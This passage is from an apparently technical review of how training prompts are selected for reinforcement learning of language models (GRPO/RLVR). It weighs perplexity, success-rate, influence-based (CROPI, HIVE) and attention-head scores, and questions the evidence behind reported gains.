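Dropping the mixed-success weight lowered the three models' scores by 19.1, 9.5 and 4.1 points, leaving all three below random selection. Dropping the difficulty weight lowered them by only 0.7 to 3.2 points. The authors conclude that selecting for difficulty alone fills the subset with problems whose rollouts all fail. They don't report how many such problems the subset contained, and each result comes from a single training run. But scores fell on all three models, and by a large amount on the two Qwen models.

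The measured difficulty of a problem may partly reflect the 4,096-token limit on answers. Some of the problems that the model never solved may have required longer solutions rather than better reasoning. They would provide no learning signal in either case, because the same limit applied during training.

This ablation tests difficulty without solvability, which turns out to differ from perplexity. If the model never solved the problems with the highest perplexity, PPL-Top should have done about as badly as the difficulty weight alone. On Qwen3-1.7B it did, to within half a point. On Qwen3-4B it scored 12.5 points higher, so that model could probably solve most of the high-perplexity problems at least some of the time. The ablation therefore supports the general account of what GRPO can learn from, but it does not show how far perplexity departs from that account.

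### Scores that go out of date

A policy's success rates change as it learns. A problem that starts at p = 0.3 gives a mixed group 94% of the time, but this falls to 34% once the policy's success rate on it reaches 0.95. The problem's rank would stay the same if it were based on a perplexity score computed before training.

Wu and colleagues found that prompts chosen using statistics from the previous stretch of training had smaller gradients than prompts chosen using the current policy. They also classed prompts as having high, low or zero gradients, and a large share changed class between steps 500 and 1,000. Even scores based on real rollouts therefore go out of date. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own weights, which they compute once before training.

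*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* describes CROPI, a method that recalculates its scores at the start of each phase of training. It estimates whether training on a prompt would move the policy in the same direction as training on a small set of validation problems. Generating new rollouts for this would be slow, since in one setting generating a batch took 320 seconds and computing the update took 36. CROPI therefore reuses rollouts from the starting model and adjusts for how likely the current policy is to generate them.

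The prompts CROPI chose changed during training. On the 100 prompts it ranked highest using validation problems from a mathematics test, the starting model's success rate fell from 0.75 at the beginning of training to about 0.53 later on, while the current policy's rose from 0.75 to 0.87. CROPI was selecting problems that were increasingly hard for the starting model but that the policy had since learned to solve fairly often. Ranking problems once with the starting model would not reproduce that progression.

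Recalculating the scores gave better results than choosing the data once, though the evidence is less clear than the paper suggests. The table shows the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the two tests that supplied the validation problems. Each selection method kept 10% of the data.

| Selection | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| Influence, chosen once | 68.6 | 68.7 |
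| Success rate, chosen once | 68.4 | 69.3 |
| CROPI, rescored each phase | 69.5 | 70.3 |

The paper attributes the lower scores of the one-time methods to a plateau. Selecting once by influence did stop helping after 500 steps, but selecting once by success rate gained 0.9 points in the second half of training, slightly more than CROPI gained. CROPI already had most of its lead over selecting once by success rate at step 500. CROPI also drew its validation problems from the test sets themselves, which may have raised its scores on those tests a little.

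CROPI relies on old rollouts, so its estimates also go stale, though in a different way. If every stored rollout for a problem is wrong, the problem's estimated gradient is zero, and it stays zero even after the policy has learned to solve the problem. CROPI can't find that problem again without new rollouts.

### Perplexity as a stand-in for success rate

Perplexity could still be useful for choosing prompts. It doesn't appear in the gradient formula, but question perplexity correlates to some degree with failure, which does. Measuring success rates also takes far more compute than scoring text. In *IRDS*, eight rollouts for each of about 40,000 problems took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs. A rough proxy could therefore be worth using if it avoided enough silent groups.

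On this view, which part of the perplexity range to keep should depend on the model and the pool. If a strong model already solves most of the pool, the problems it solves only some of the time will lie towards the high-perplexity end, and PPL-Top should help. For a weak model that fails on most of the pool, those problems will lie towards the low end, and PPL-Top should hurt. PPL-Middle should work best when the model solves about half the pool. Selecting by perplexity could therefore help one model and hurt another.

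The difficulty is that the correlations Sun and colleagues found between question perplexity and success were only around −0.2. Suppose, as a simplification, that perplexity and difficulty both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2. The fifth of the questions with the highest perplexity lies on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so these questions are

$$0.2 \times 1.4 = 0.28$$

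standard deviations harder than average. PPL-Middle leaves the average difficulty unchanged and reduces the variance of difficulty by only about 4%. A subset chosen this way would have almost the same mix of easy, medium and impossible problems as a random one. Real success rates follow a U-shape rather than a bell curve, but that is unlikely to turn so weak a proxy into a strong one.

This makes the large gain on Qwen3-4B harder to explain. With 20% of the pool, PPL-Middle scored 62.9 on that model, close to the 63.8 from selecting by mixed success alone. If the gain came from selecting by difficulty, PPL-Middle's perplexity scores would have to track success much more closely than question perplexity does. Li and colleagues scored answers instead of questions, and don't report how closely those scores track success. The gain could also have a different cause, such as answers that finish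 within the token limit.

Their results on the other models fit the idea that a problem's usefulness depends on the model being trained. They describe a fixed scoring model for perplexity, and if they used the same one throughout, PPL-Middle selected exactly the same problems for all three models. Those problems gave a large gain over a random subset on Qwen3-4B but no clear gain on the other two, so their usefulness to Qwen3-4B did not come from the text alone.

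PPL-Top also did best on the strongest of these three models, as the proxy argument implies it should. But when Tang and colleagues tested PPL-Top, its largest gain was on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the weakest of their three models before training. That gain was only 1.5 points, so it is only weak evidence against the argument.

A proxy may do better if it is regularly recomputed with the current policy and isn't the only filter. HIVE, Wu and colleagues' selection method, first uses past rewards and the entropy of past answers to reject prompts that have probably become silent. It then computes the entropy of the question's tokens under the current policy, which is closely related to the question's perplexity, and keeps the prompts at or above the median. This second check added less than a second to each training step.

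Across five models, HIVE scored 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than GRESO, a filter that uses only past rewards, and needed 6% to 38% fewer rollouts. The two methods differ in more than the question-entropy check, so the check may not explain all of the improvement. HIVE also comes with a proof that ranking prompts by question entropy usually agrees with ranking them by answer entropy. However, the proof assumes that the two are linearly related with a small error, which is most of what a sceptic would question.

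### Another score on fixed text

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, tested a different score that needs only one pass over the question. Like a perplexity score, it comes from fixed text and a model that has not yet started GRPO. They found that its effect depended on the model, the pool and the final test. They did not test perplexity or compare SFT with reinforcement learning.

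They looked for attention heads, small components of the network, that matter especially for mathematical reasoning. They switched off each of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted the text of hard problems and of trivial ones. They kept the 46 heads whose removal had the largest effect on hard problems after subtracting half the effect on trivial ones. A question's score is how strongly it activates these heads, corrected for its length.

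Questions with high scores do not always make the best training data. Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the tenth of DAPO-Math with the highest scores, the tenth with the lowest, a middle tenth and a random tenth, with five seeds each. The lowest tenth gave the best results on three tests of medium difficulty, beating random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points, but it did 1.6 points worse than random selection on AIME 2024. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the highest tenth did best on three of four tests. On a narrower pool of only competition problems, no choice differed detectably from random selection.

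Chen and colleagues suggest that silent groups caused the reversal, because the smaller model could rarely solve the questions with low scores and GRPO therefore had little to learn from them. But they don't report what share of that model's groups were silent, and the score was only weakly related to difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.125 with the larger model's success rate. The reversal is also uncertain, since it rests on three seeds and results for the highest tenth varied by three points or more between seeds on three of the four tests.

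For the larger model, the reported share of silent groups at the end of training, with 16 rollouts per question, was 28% for the lowest tenth, 24% for the middle tenth, 40% for the random tenth and 44% for the highest. The lowest tenth, which was the best subset, thus had fewer silent groups than random selection, as expected from the gradient argument. But the middle tenth had fewer still and did worse on the three medium tests. The LIMR subset, from the pool of competition problems, had only 7% and still trailed random selection on AIME 2024. Avoiding silent groups seems helpful but not sufficient, because mixed rewards don't guarantee that what the policy learns will carry over to the test.

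The study also found a rank correlation of −0.21 between question length and success, about as strong as the one Sun and colleagues found for question perplexity on the same pool. Longer questions therefore tend to be slightly harder, and length should be about as good a proxy for difficulty as perplexity. Yet in GRPO the length rule usually did worse than random selection, while the perplexity rules usually did not. The correlation with success rate can't by itself explain both results, although the length rule also counted tokens in the stored answer.

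The missing measurement is the share of silent groups in the subsets that the perplexity and length rules choose. Li and colleagues report that 76% to 78% of the problems their method selected for the Qwen models had mixed results. They recorded eight verdicts for every problem in their pool, so the same count could be made for PPL-Top, PPL-Middle and the longest items without further training. If PPL-Middle's subset had many more mixed groups than a random one for Qwen3-4B but not for Qwen3-1.7B, the proxy argument would explain the difference between the two models. If the shares were about equal, the gain would need another explanation.
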